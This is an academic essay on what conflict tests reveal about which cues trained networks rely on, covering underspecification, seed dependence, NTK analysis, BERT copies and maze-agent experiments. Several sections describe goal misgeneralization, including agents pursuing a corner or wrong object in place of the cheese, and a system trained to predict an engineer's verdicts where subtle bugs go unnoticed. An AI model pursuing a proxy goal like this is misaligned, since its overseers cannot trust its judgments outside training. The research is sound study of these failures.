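Sober replied that the example changes only which balls count as winners. The toy still sorts by size and not by colour, whether the aim is to reach the bottom or to stay at the top. Nature also has no such ambiguity, because selection favours traits that help survival and reproduction. In 2011, Diéguez made this clearer by adding one machine that destroys the balls left at the top and another that copies those at the bottom, which leaves little doubt about what the process selected.

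Sober's reply seems right, and it applies to classifiers too. What people want from the network determines whether colour is the intended cue, but not whether colour changes the output. Similarly, the value of the residue depends on whether people are after flour or gold.

Sober (2008) notes that Fodor conceded there is a fact of the matter about which trait the toy selects for. Fodor's remaining, and better, argument was that selection works through such varied mechanisms that no single theory can cover them all. A similar objection applies to conflict tests, because researchers apply one procedure to networks that may work in quite different ways. The toy's holes treat every ball alike, so how it would handle a large green ball reveals how it handled the small ones. A network might process some pictures differently from others, so its response to a conflict picture may not reveal how it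 handled the training pictures.

### Whether a known mechanism settles the question

Researchers can inspect a trained network even more completely than Sober's toy, since they can read every weight and follow every step of the calculation. The weights determine the output for every possible input, so they settle what the training pictures left open about what the network "relied on", in the sense of effect. Researchers can find this out by running the network on a conflict picture, without interpreting the weights.

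A conflict test directly measures reliance in this sense. We can find out whether the network's answer for a red square would change if the square were blue by showing it a blue square, even though no such picture occurred in training. The test works only if the new picture changes one cue and holds the other fixed. Changing the colour of a drawn square alters nothing else, but style transfer can disturb a cat's outline while replacing its fur.

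Internal use is harder to establish. Suppose a program follows the rule "if shape and colour agree, report the shape; if they disagree, report the colour". For all four pictures, it gives the same output as a program that reads only colour. We would conclude from every conflict test that it used colour, but it copied its answer from the shape for every training picture. Testing more pictures can't distinguish the two programs, because their outputs are always the same.

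Reading the code distinguishes the programs, but it doesn't quite settle which cue the first one relied on. Shape supplied the answer for each red square, but only because the program had checked that the colour agreed. The answer would have changed if the colour had changed, but not if the shape had. One can reasonably describe colour as controlling the output and shape as supplying it. So even a fully known mechanism can be described in more than one way. Sober's toy avoids this only because its mechanism is so simple.

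Training would be unlikely to produce this program, since the rule for disagreements would never have run. But the program shows that inferring internal use from a conflict result requires assuming that the network processes conflict pictures in the same way as agreeing ones. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that, in experiments on language models, showing that a change alters the output supports a claim about effects under the tested conditions but does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism. Researchers can look for internal use more directly by altering a network's activations, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that such experiments can make a network appear to use a feature that plays no part in its normal operation.

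Supporters and critics of conflict tests therefore often make compatible claims. The argument that a trained network is a fixed function establishes reliance in the sense of effect. Hase and colleagues, who object that people expect an explanation to reflect what a network learned, seem to mean something closer to internal use.

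## What training fixes when cues always agree, and what a few exceptions change

A conflict test shows how a trained network responds to a blue square, but training on red squares and blue circles may not have produced that response. In the simplest network that can use both cues, training doesn't affect that response.

### Two weights and one constraint

Let s be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let t be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The label y is 1 for A and −1 for B, so s = t = y in every training picture. The network has one weight per cue and computes

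f = w<sub>s</sub>s + w<sub>t</sub>t.

The network outputs A if f is positive and B if f is negative. It is trained to reduce a loss equal to half the squared error, ½(f − y)². On a red square or a blue circle, f equals (w<sub>s</sub> + w<sub>t</sub>)y, so the loss is ½(w<sub>s</sub> + w<sub>t</sub> − 1)².

*Gradient descent* changes each weight in small steps, in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Both weights have the same slope, w<sub>s</sub> + w<sub>t</sub> − 1, because only their sum affects the loss. Each step therefore changes both by the same amount, so the sum moves to 1 and the difference w<sub>s</sub> − w<sub>t</sub> never changes.

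The blue square is the input (1, −1), and the output for it is the difference between the network's two weights. That difference is the same after training as before, so two runs with different starting weights can classify the blue square in opposite ways.

| | Starting weights (shape, colour) | Final weights (shape, colour) | Output for the blue square, before and after | Cue it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
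| First run | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4 | Shape |
| Second run | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.45, 0.55 | −0.1 | Colour |

Both networks output exactly 1 for a red square and −1 for a blue circle.

This example supports both sides of the dispute over conflict tests. In the first network, shape contributes 0.7 to the answer for a red square and colour contributes 0.3, so the conflict test correctly identifies the cue that contributes more on the training pictures. But training added 0.4 to each weight, so shape's lead came entirely from the random starting weights. A researcher who concluded that this data teaches networks to prefer shape would be wrong.

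*Weight decay*, a common addition to training, penalises large weights. With a penalty of ½λ(w<sub>s</sub>² + w<sub>t</sub>²), the difference between the weights shrinks as exp(−λ·time), where time is the number of steps multiplied by their size, and their sum settles at 2/(2 + λ). For λ = 0.01, both weights approach 0.4975, whatever their starting values. A forced choice between A and B would not reveal this convergence, because a difference that shrinks exponentially never changes sign. The first network still labels the blue square A after 500 units of time, when its output has fallen from 0.4 to about 0.003.

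The scale of the inputs also affects which cue the network relies on. Suppose colour is replaced with a high-contrast texture that enters the network as 2 or −2 instead of 1 or −1. Each step now changes the texture weight twice as much as the shape weight, and each unit of texture weight counts double in the output. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for texture, contributing 0.2 and 0.8 to the output. On a conflict input the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it follows texture. With a large enough head start, shape can still determine the output, but the first run's start of (0.3, −0.1) is not enough, because the contributions end at 0.48 for shape and 0.52 for texture. The labels don't favour texture, and the researcher could reverse the result by rescaling the inputs.

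### How far the result carries over to deep networks

Training leaves the conflict response unchanged in a single-layer network, but the response can change when there are two layers. Suppose each cue passes through two weights in a row, so that its contribution is their product, and the two weights in each pair start out equal. Each contribution then grows in proportion to its current size, so training preserves the ratio between the cues' contributions instead of the difference. Contributions that start at 0.1 for shape and 0.2 for colour end at ⅓ and ⅔, compared with 0.45 and 0.55 in the single layer. The output for the blue square moves from −0.1 to −0.33, which means training has amplified the initial preference for colour even though the data gave no reason for it.

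For very wide networks there is a general formula. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied a measure of similarity between inputs, K(x, x′), which reflects how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. This *neural tangent kernel* normally changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the resulting outputs for squared loss. At the end of training, the output for a new input x is

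f(x) = f<sub>0</sub>(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)<sup>−1</sup> (Y − f<sub>0</sub>(X)),

where X stands for the training inputs, Y for their labels and f<sub>0</sub> for the network before training. The first term is the initial output. The second is a correction, which weights the errors on the training inputs by their similarity to x. The inverse in the middle allows for similarities among the training inputs themselves.

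In the two-weight network, the similarity of two inputs is ss′ + tt′. For a blue square and a red square this is 1 − 1 = 0, so the correction is zero and the output keeps its initial value. If the texture scale is doubled, the similarity is 1 − 4 = −3, so raising the output for one square lowers it for the other.

A wide network need not treat the cues so evenly. Suppose a blue square has a similarity of 0.4 to a red square and 0.6 to a blue circle, the red square and blue circle have a similarity of 0.2, and every picture has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the initial outputs are all zero, the trained network's output for the blue square is (0.4 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.2) = −0.25. The network follows colour because its architecture makes the two blue pictures more similar than the two squares. Random initial outputs scatter the result around this average in a normal distribution, which Lee and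 colleagues derive. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 69% of seeds would produce a network that follows colour, and 31% would produce one that follows shape.

The formula is exact only at infinite width. Lee and colleagues found that it described finite networks well, including a wide version of a standard image architecture, and that the kernel changed less during training in wider networks. But *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) points to simple functions that finite networks can learn efficiently and the fixed kernel cannot. A network whose kernel changes may treat two squares as more alike as it trains, which the formula rules out. For a network like ResNet-50, the formula is best read as a list of what a conflict response can depend on, namely the starting weights and the similarities built into the architecture.

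Experiments with deep networks support the second item. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, built images with two channels, each of which was enough to determine the class. In each channel, the class appeared as a shift along one chosen pattern of pixels. After training, the researchers blanked one channel at a time. For many pairs of patterns, a ResNet-18 used one channel and completely ignored the other. Which channel it used depended on how sensitive the architecture was to each pattern before training. Convolutional networks could rely on the weaker of two signals, even when the other was twice as strong, if the architecture was more sensitive to the weaker signal's pattern. The blanked images never occurred in training, but a network that still classifies them correctly must be getting the class from the remaining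 channel.

Whether a network uses the easier cue can depend on its architecture and on the cue's pattern. In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took small colour photographs, sorted into two groups, and added a channel that identified the group through a single weighted sum of its pixels. A fully connected network always used the extra channel. Two convolutional networks used it only when its pattern ranked high. Otherwise they relied on the photographs alone, which required a more complicated solution and gave worse test accuracy.

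"Easy" therefore has to mean easy for a particular architecture. Hermann and colleagues call this a cue's *availability*, and distinguish it from *predictivity*, which is how reliably the cue indicates the label. When cues always agree, they are equally predictive, so only availability and the network's random initial weights can determine which cue it relies on. Hermann and Lampinen found that their trained networks preferred colour, then shape, then texture, and that before training, colour was already the easiest of the three for a simple classifier to read out and texture the hardest.

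### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure "underspecified" if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. In the two-weight network, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is a perfect solution.

Epidemic forecasting has the same structure. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early case numbers grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so they determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient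 descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

Genetics has real tied cues, because many genetic variants are almost perfectly correlated. Researchers who predict a trait from a genome therefore usually keep one variant from each correlated cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health study. The predictors' accuracy varied far more widely on other participants, and accuracy on the British participants was a poor guide to it (rank correlation 0.135).

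D'Amour and colleagues separate such cases from *structural* failures, in which the training data rewards the wrong cue. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have used information missing from the image, so the most accurate predictor had to use them. If a failure is structural, networks trained in the same way should all fail in the same way, whereas underspecification lets them differ even when only the seed changes. Disagreement between runs therefore shows that the data didn't determine which cue the network would use. Runs can also agree without the data determining the cue, because they may share an inductive bias that does. For example, the two-weight network with a double-scale texture follows texture on every run that starts from zero, although the labels never favour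 it.

Researchers can also produce the alternative solutions deliberately. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) train several models on the same data and penalise them for responding to the same small changes in the input. In the two-weight network, this penalty would permit the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), one using only shape and the other only colour. The method produced three models for answering questions about photographs that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data, although attribution maps indicated that they relied on different parts of the picture. This shows that the other solutions exist within the same architecture, but not that they are likely, since Teney and colleagues needed the penalty to find cues that ordinary training ignored.

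*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from labels to the goals of agents, which are systems that choose actions and receive a score for them. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two scoring rules if both rules have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. On red squares and blue circles, for example, giving one point for the label that matches the shape is ambiguous with giving one point for the label that matches the colour. The paper's example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. If the engineer is always right in training, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same score. The two predictions differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

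Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, and the environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, then the method may return an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Gradient descent from a known start doesn't fit the first assumption, because it tends to reach some optimal solutions rather than others, as the texture example shows. Someone who understood this bias could predict the outcome. The lemma shows that training scores alone can't guarantee that the agent will pursue the right goal elsewhere.

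### One exception in a hundred

Now let a fraction e of the training pictures be conflicts, blue squares and red circles, with labels that follow the shape. On these pictures the output is (w<sub>s</sub> − w<sub>t</sub>)y, so the average loss becomes

½(1 − e)(w<sub>s</sub> + w<sub>t</sub> − 1)² + ½e(w<sub>s</sub> − w<sub>t</sub> − 1)².

The loss is zero only if the sum and the difference of the weights both equal 1, so the weights must be (1, 0). This holds for any e above zero, even if only one picture in a million is a conflict. Without weight decay, the starting weights therefore no longer affect where training ends.

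They do affect how long it takes. The error in the sum shrinks as exp(−2(1 − e)·time), and the error in the difference only as exp(−2e·time). With e = 0.01:

| | Error in the sum | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of decay | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Time to halve | 0.35 | 35 |
| Time to fall to 1% | 2.3 | 230 |

In the second run, which starts at (0.1, 0.2), the sum is almost exactly 1 by time 2.3, and the network labels 99% of the training pictures correctly. Its output for the blue square has only risen from −0.1 to −0.05, so it still follows colour. It switches to shape at about time 4.8. A network that starts with all its weight on colour, at (0, 1), doesn't switch until about time 35. Stopping training at 99% accuracy can therefore leave a network that follows colour, even though every exception in the data favours shape.

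With weight decay, the difference settles at 2e/(2e + λ) instead of 1. This value is 0.67 if e and λ are both 0.01, and 0.17 if e falls to 0.001.

An experiment in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) isolates the effect of frequency. The control data contained two copies of every image, one with an added channel that agreed with the label and one with an added channel that opposed it. The researchers then skewed the balance by repeating some images. This added no new images, so any function that fits one data set perfectly also fits the other. Gradient descent on the skewed data still produced greater reliance on the added channel, as expected from the two decay rates.

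The two rates are an example of a more general result. Jacot and colleagues show that a very wide network learns fastest along the largest principal components of its kernel, which are the patterns across the training inputs that the kernel weights most heavily. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds, mainly for linear networks, that shortcut cues correspond to these large components. It also finds that these cues contribute more to the output even after training has converged, so longer training may not fully solve the problem outside the two-weight case.

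Exceptions also push the solution toward whichever cue their labels follow. If the labels on the blue squares and red circles followed colour, the solution would be (0, 1). Similarly, Friedl and colleagues prove for the code example that if the engineer makes mistakes with a learnable pattern during training, every fully optimal agent predicts the engineer's verdict rather than the truth.

### How many exceptions it takes in practice

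In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured the effect in agents that learn by trial and error. In one environment, a simulated mouse moves through randomly generated mazes and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so heading for the corner works almost as well as heading for the cheese. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is a *distinguishing level*, the equivalent of a conflict input. The researchers varied the share of these mazes in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

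| Environment | What usually goes together in training | Approximate share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese and the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and a dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes still did well on ordinary mazes but pursued the wrong object in distinguishing ones. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found 2% to be enough in a coin-collecting game, but they tried no smaller share. Training for substantially longer helped slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

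Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a small share of distinguishing levels may fail. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and these levels make up a share α of training, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most α in average reward. A training method that stops within a tolerance ε of the best possible score may therefore return this policy whenever α ≤ ε. The theorem shows only that this can happen, but the thresholds in the table are evidence that it does. Their tenfold spread suggests that no single percentage of exceptions is safe.

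Their remedy is to choose mazes by *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best score available in that maze. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so training uses them more often. In the two-weight network, this amounts to raising e, and going from 0.01 to 0.5 would make the difference converge 50 times as fast. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most powerful version calculated the best score exactly and did well in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. When the same method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse in Keys and Chests than training on randomly drawn mazes.

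A method that only selects among existing mazes cannot find distinguishing levels if there are none. A version that could also edit mazes, and so create such levels, succeeded even then.

In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks to recognise one property, such as shape, while a second property matched it with a probability between 0.1, which is chance for ten categories, and 0.9. At every level of agreement, the target property was easier to read out of the network than before training. The second property mostly stayed as readable as before or became less so, though it became slightly more readable at 0.9. One exception in ten was therefore enough for these networks to represent the target property strongly, although this doesn't prove that they used it.

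Their other experiment shows that counting exceptions is not enough to predict which feature a network will rely on. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros with two features. A single weighted sum could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required a network to detect whether two conditions differed. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The researchers tested the network's reliance on each feature by making each uninformative in turn, and found that it relied more on the easy one even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. If the two features err independently, they conflict in 26% of the examples, and the hard one is right in about 69% of those conflicts. The two-weight network would have favoured the hard feature on this data, because it receives both cues as inputs. A real network first has to learn to compute the cues, and it learns little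 from an exception about a cue it cannot yet extract.

### A repaired network is a different network

Hase and colleagues alter training data for another purpose, to make the inputs of an importance test familiar to the model. Their *Counterfactual Training* adds to each batch a second copy of every text, with between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six data sets. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, on a set of questions about medical trials, and one data set showed no loss. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and it hardly mattered any longer whether the researchers deleted words, masked them or replaced them with zeros.

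This amounts to training for suppression tests. For the colour and shape classifier, it would mean adding grey squares and shapeless red patches labelled A, and grey circles and shapeless blue patches labelled B. If such pictures make up half of the training set, with colour and shape missing equally often, the two-weight network ends at (0.6, 0.6) from every start. It labels everything correctly, and a suppression test would show that either cue is enough. But the first run had ended at (0.7, 0.3) and the second at (0.45, 0.55). Since the new training gives the same result for both, testing the new network can't show which of the two a researcher had before.

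Adding conflicts with shape labels has the same effect, since both networks then move to (1, 0). This is useful to anyone who wants a classifier that follows shape, and it may be worth a small loss of accuracy. But it doesn't show what the original classifier relied on, because retraining produces what Hase and colleagues call a different model. The original difference appears only in each network's output for its first blue square, before any weight has changed, and that output is the result of a conflict test.

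## How regular conflict responses are across training runs

Critics sometimes call a network's responses to conflict inputs arbitrary. The word can mean at least three things here:

- A response is *undetermined by the data* if networks that respond differently could fit the training examples equally well.
- It is *seed-dependent* if networks that differ only in their seed respond differently.
- It is *inconsistent* if a single network follows colour on some conflict inputs and shape on others, with no evident pattern.

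When cues always agree in training, the training data don't determine how a network responds when the cues conflict. The response may still be the same across seeds, because networks of the same design may share an inductive bias towards one cue. Even a response that varies with the seed can show what a network uses. For example, the two runs of the two-weight network followed different cues on the blue square, but each followed the cue that contributed more to its answers in training.

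Inconsistent responses are harder to interpret. If a network labels half of all red circles A and the other half B, a researcher can't tell which cue it follows. The network may still be consistently following some other property, as a series of maze experiments shows.

### The yellow gem and the red line

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. They then replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, which matched the old goal in colour and shape respectively. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. They report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, so this looked like a regular preference for colour.

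*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined the images the agent received. The software shrinks each image from 512 pixels a side to 64. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. An agent with no preference might go to whichever object was visible and choose at random when both or neither were. It would reach the gem in about 65% of mazes, which is 50% plus half the gap between the two objects' visibility (80% and 50%). The observed 89% should be compared with this 65%, and it still suggests a preference for the gem.

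Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze, with a five-by-five grid, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This cut the computing time for a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and they trained over 1,000 agents. In most set-ups, they trained 100 agents with different seeds, which fixed both the starting weights and the training mazes, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. With that many test mazes, chance moves an agent's percentage by only a point or two, so large differences between agents are real.

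The researchers recorded which object each agent reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about four steps and an agent moving at random about 96, so they could use the step count to distinguish an agent that competently pursued the wrong object from one that no longer worked. An agent can also step on one object by accident on its way to the other. When the researchers paired a yellow line with an invisible object, the agent stepped on the invisible one first in about 20% of mazes, so they counted reaching one object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

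Most of the first 100 agents strongly favoured the yellow gem over the red line. Several had no preference, although they still reached the objects efficiently. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Green, like red, is not yellow, so agents that prioritised colour over shape should still have gone to the gem. Many went to the green line, but others still chose the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object.

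### What the agents had learned to detect

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has full red, full green and no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think which it uses depends largely on the random seed.

Suppose the background is black and an agent uses only the green channel. A red line is invisible in that channel, so the agent goes to the gem. A green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while the gem has a different shape, so the agent goes to the green line. An agent that uses only the red channel makes the opposite choices.

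| Channel the agent uses | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Gem (seems to follow colour) | Green line (seems to follow shape) |
| Red | Red line (seems to follow shape) | Gem (seems to follow colour) |

On this account, every agent seems to follow colour in one test and shape in the other, although it finds its goal the same way in both.

To check the explanation, the researchers trained 100 new agents in mazes with black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If channels explain the original result, agents that favour the green line over the red line should also favour the gem over the red line. In a linear regression, preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation among agents in preference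 for the gem (R² = 0.56), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.75.

The channel explanation is well supported but incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to prefer lines, with a weaker preference for green. Shape also seems to matter within a channel, since an agent that uses only green can detect both the gem and the green line, and something other than the channel must make it go to the line. A further 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to generalise as intended, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which the researchers could not explain.

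The textured backgrounds in the earlier mazes contained unequal amounts of red, green and blue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this imbalance is why so many agents in those mazes avoided the red line. On black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. If they are right, the background colors caused the consistency across seeds in the earlier mazes.

For many agents, the important difference was between red and green light, although the testers had described the choice as colour against shape. The training data did not determine the agents' responses, which varied with the random seed and looked inconsistent when described in the testers' terms. The responses still revealed something real about each agent, but the researchers could see this only after adding a second conflict pair.

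The face experiments by Scimeca and colleagues may have a similar problem. The researchers trained networks on photographs in which age, gender and ethnicity each predicted the label perfectly. The networks labelled new photographs correctly when the three cues agreed, but no single cue accounted for their answers when the cues conflicted. The researchers suspect that the networks used a cue that nobody had labelled. The networks could also have combined the three cues. With two values per cue, a network that took a majority vote would match each cue on 75% of the possible combinations, so no single cue would account for its answers.

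### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. Another did worse than random movement when each line was a single primary colour. Two seemed to ignore the blue channel.

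With so many agents and tests, some extreme scores will appear by chance, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one as a probable statistical artefact. The clear cases are harder to dismiss because each score comes from 1,000 mazes. If one seed in 512 produces a certain kind of agent, ten training runs have about a 2% chance of including one, and 100 runs about an 18% chance. Training the largest models hundreds of times is not feasible, so they warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold for the same model trained with another seed.

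### One hundred copies of BERT

Seeds also matter for language models that learn from ordinary text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence implies the other. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On new pairs from the same collection, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of labels on average.

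The researchers then used HANS, a test set that includes sentence pairs on which grammar conflicts with simple shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies on shared words will answer that it does. On such swaps of subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

This wide range comes from one of the six main categories in HANS, where the sentences share their words but the first does not imply the second. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, while the copies performed fairly consistently on the other five categories. Even the best copy got a third of the swaps wrong, compared with half for guessing. No copy therefore followed grammar consistently, though some did consistently follow shared words.

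The ordinary test pairs also contain a few conflicts of this kind. In one, a man leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows another called Gray Cloud, and the second sentence swaps the horses' names. All 100 copies got it wrong. McCoy and colleagues take such errors as further evidence that the copies relied on shared words. Since the pair comes from the same source as the training data, unfamiliar sentence style is a less likely explanation for this error than for those on HANS.

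### Whether the copies differ on ordinary sentences

Disagreement on HANS doesn't show whether the copies also treat ordinary sentences differently. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, provide evidence on this question from the same 100 copies. They mixed the weights of two copies,

mixed weights = α × (weights of copy 1) + (1 − α) × (weights of copy 2),

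varied α from 0 to 1, and measured the mixture's loss on ordinary MNLI pairs.

Mixtures of two copies had a low loss when both copies had done well on the pairs with shared words, or when both had done badly. Mixing one of each raised the loss. The researchers could therefore sort the copies into two groups using only ordinary sentences, and the groups predicted performance on the conflict pairs.

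This makes it unlikely that the copies differ only in how they extrapolate. It doesn't prove that they process ordinary sentences differently, because the high loss belongs to mixtures that nobody trained. But Juneja and colleagues also found that performance on ordinary pairs differed significantly between the groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the internal features of the two kinds of copy differ mainly in BERT's later layers.

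Both groups of copies tended to use a shortcut. The larger group was sensitive to grammatical structure, but it tended to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept". Copies that avoided this error tended to be in the group that judged by shared words. A researcher who tested only swaps would have concluded that the larger group had simply learned more grammar.

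Longer training would probably not remove the difference. Juneja and colleagues followed copies during training on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Copies near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved to the larger group, but those in the middle of either group became more settled there.

### BERT has a seed too

All 100 copies started from the same version of BERT, which came from a single training run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 versions of BERT from scratch with different seeds, then trained each version several times on MNLI and other tasks. The table shows how often two of the resulting networks gave the same answer.

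| | Same version of BERT | Different versions of BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Changing the version of BERT reduced agreement more on the conflict pairs than on ordinary ones. Accuracy on the conflict pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points between versions. Results from training one version of BERT a hundred times therefore understate how much the whole procedure can vary.

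The same study suggests that the effect of a change in training can be more regular than the scores. Sellam and colleagues tested networks that decide which person a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely each network's gender bias for an occupation correlated with the share of women in it. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across versions of BERT, though overall accuracy hardly differed. When they trained every version further on text with many of the gendered pronouns swapped, the correlation fell for most versions, and the average fell from 0.42 to 0.26.

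A researcher with one version of BERT could have measured almost any level of bias, but would probably have seen it fall after the extra training. Comparing each network with its retrained version removes much of the variation between seeds. This supports using conflict tests to measure the effect of a training method, even where a single network's score is weak evidence about the procedure that produced it.

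### When every seed follows the same cue

In other experiments, networks trained from different seeds respond almost identically. Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network on simple drawn shapes whose colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Across the ten repetitions, all three types classified nearly every conflict input by colour. For two of the types, accuracy on the other cues was at the 33% expected from a network that uses colour alone. The third, a ResNet, also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the predictive cues, the networks relied on size instead.

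They explain the order by how complex a function each cue requires. They measured this roughly by looking, for each cue, for the smallest ResNet that could learn to sort the training pictures by that cue with less than 1% error.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The theory is that far more settings of a network's weights compute simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. To test this, Scimeca and colleagues took networks they had trained to use shape, shifted their weights at random, and trained them again on pictures where the cues agreed. As the shifts grew, the networks increasingly ended up following colour. Networks that started with colour kept following it even after large shifts.

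The measure uses ResNets, so it captures what is simple for a ResNet, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call a cue's availability. It still helps explain why responses are consistent across seeds here but vary in the maze. Colour needed about a quarter as many parameters as the next cue, whereas the red and green channels make it equally easy to find a yellow line on a black background. When one cue has a large lead, random starting weights rarely change which cue a network follows. In the earlier wide-network example, 69% of seeds followed colour. If colour's average lead were four times as large, about 98% would.

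Agreement between seeds is evidence of a strong inductive bias, and it makes the result a good guide to what the training procedure will produce. But the networks could all follow colour in a conflict and still rely on shape as well, for example if every network gave 3 points for colour and 2 for shape.

### Runs that never settle

Some networks do not settle on either cue. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and another moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both rules give the right question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", and they agreed on every question in training. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives the right question, while the first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

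The models also had to copy some statements unchanged. The researchers varied these statements and trained models from 50 random seeds on each version. Every model was 100% accurate on new questions like those in training. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as the second unicorn sentence does, no model learned the grammatical rule. When all the copied statements had such a clause, the models strongly favoured that rule. The copied statements made the conflict response far more regular, even though they contained no questions and so could not show which rule was right.

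Mixing the two kinds of statement produced different outcomes for different seeds. Some runs settled on a rule and ended at either 100% or 0% on the conflict sentences. Others swung between the rules during training and applied neither universally. Accuracy on the agreeing sentences stayed stable throughout. For an unsettled run, the result of a conflict test depends on when the researcher stops training, and a single test would not reveal this.

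### Drift towards a constant

Networks also show some regularity in how they respond to unfamiliar inputs in general. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach a constant. This constant is usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in training. The pattern held for both convolutional networks and transformers, across eight data sets that included noisy photographs, sketches and product reviews.

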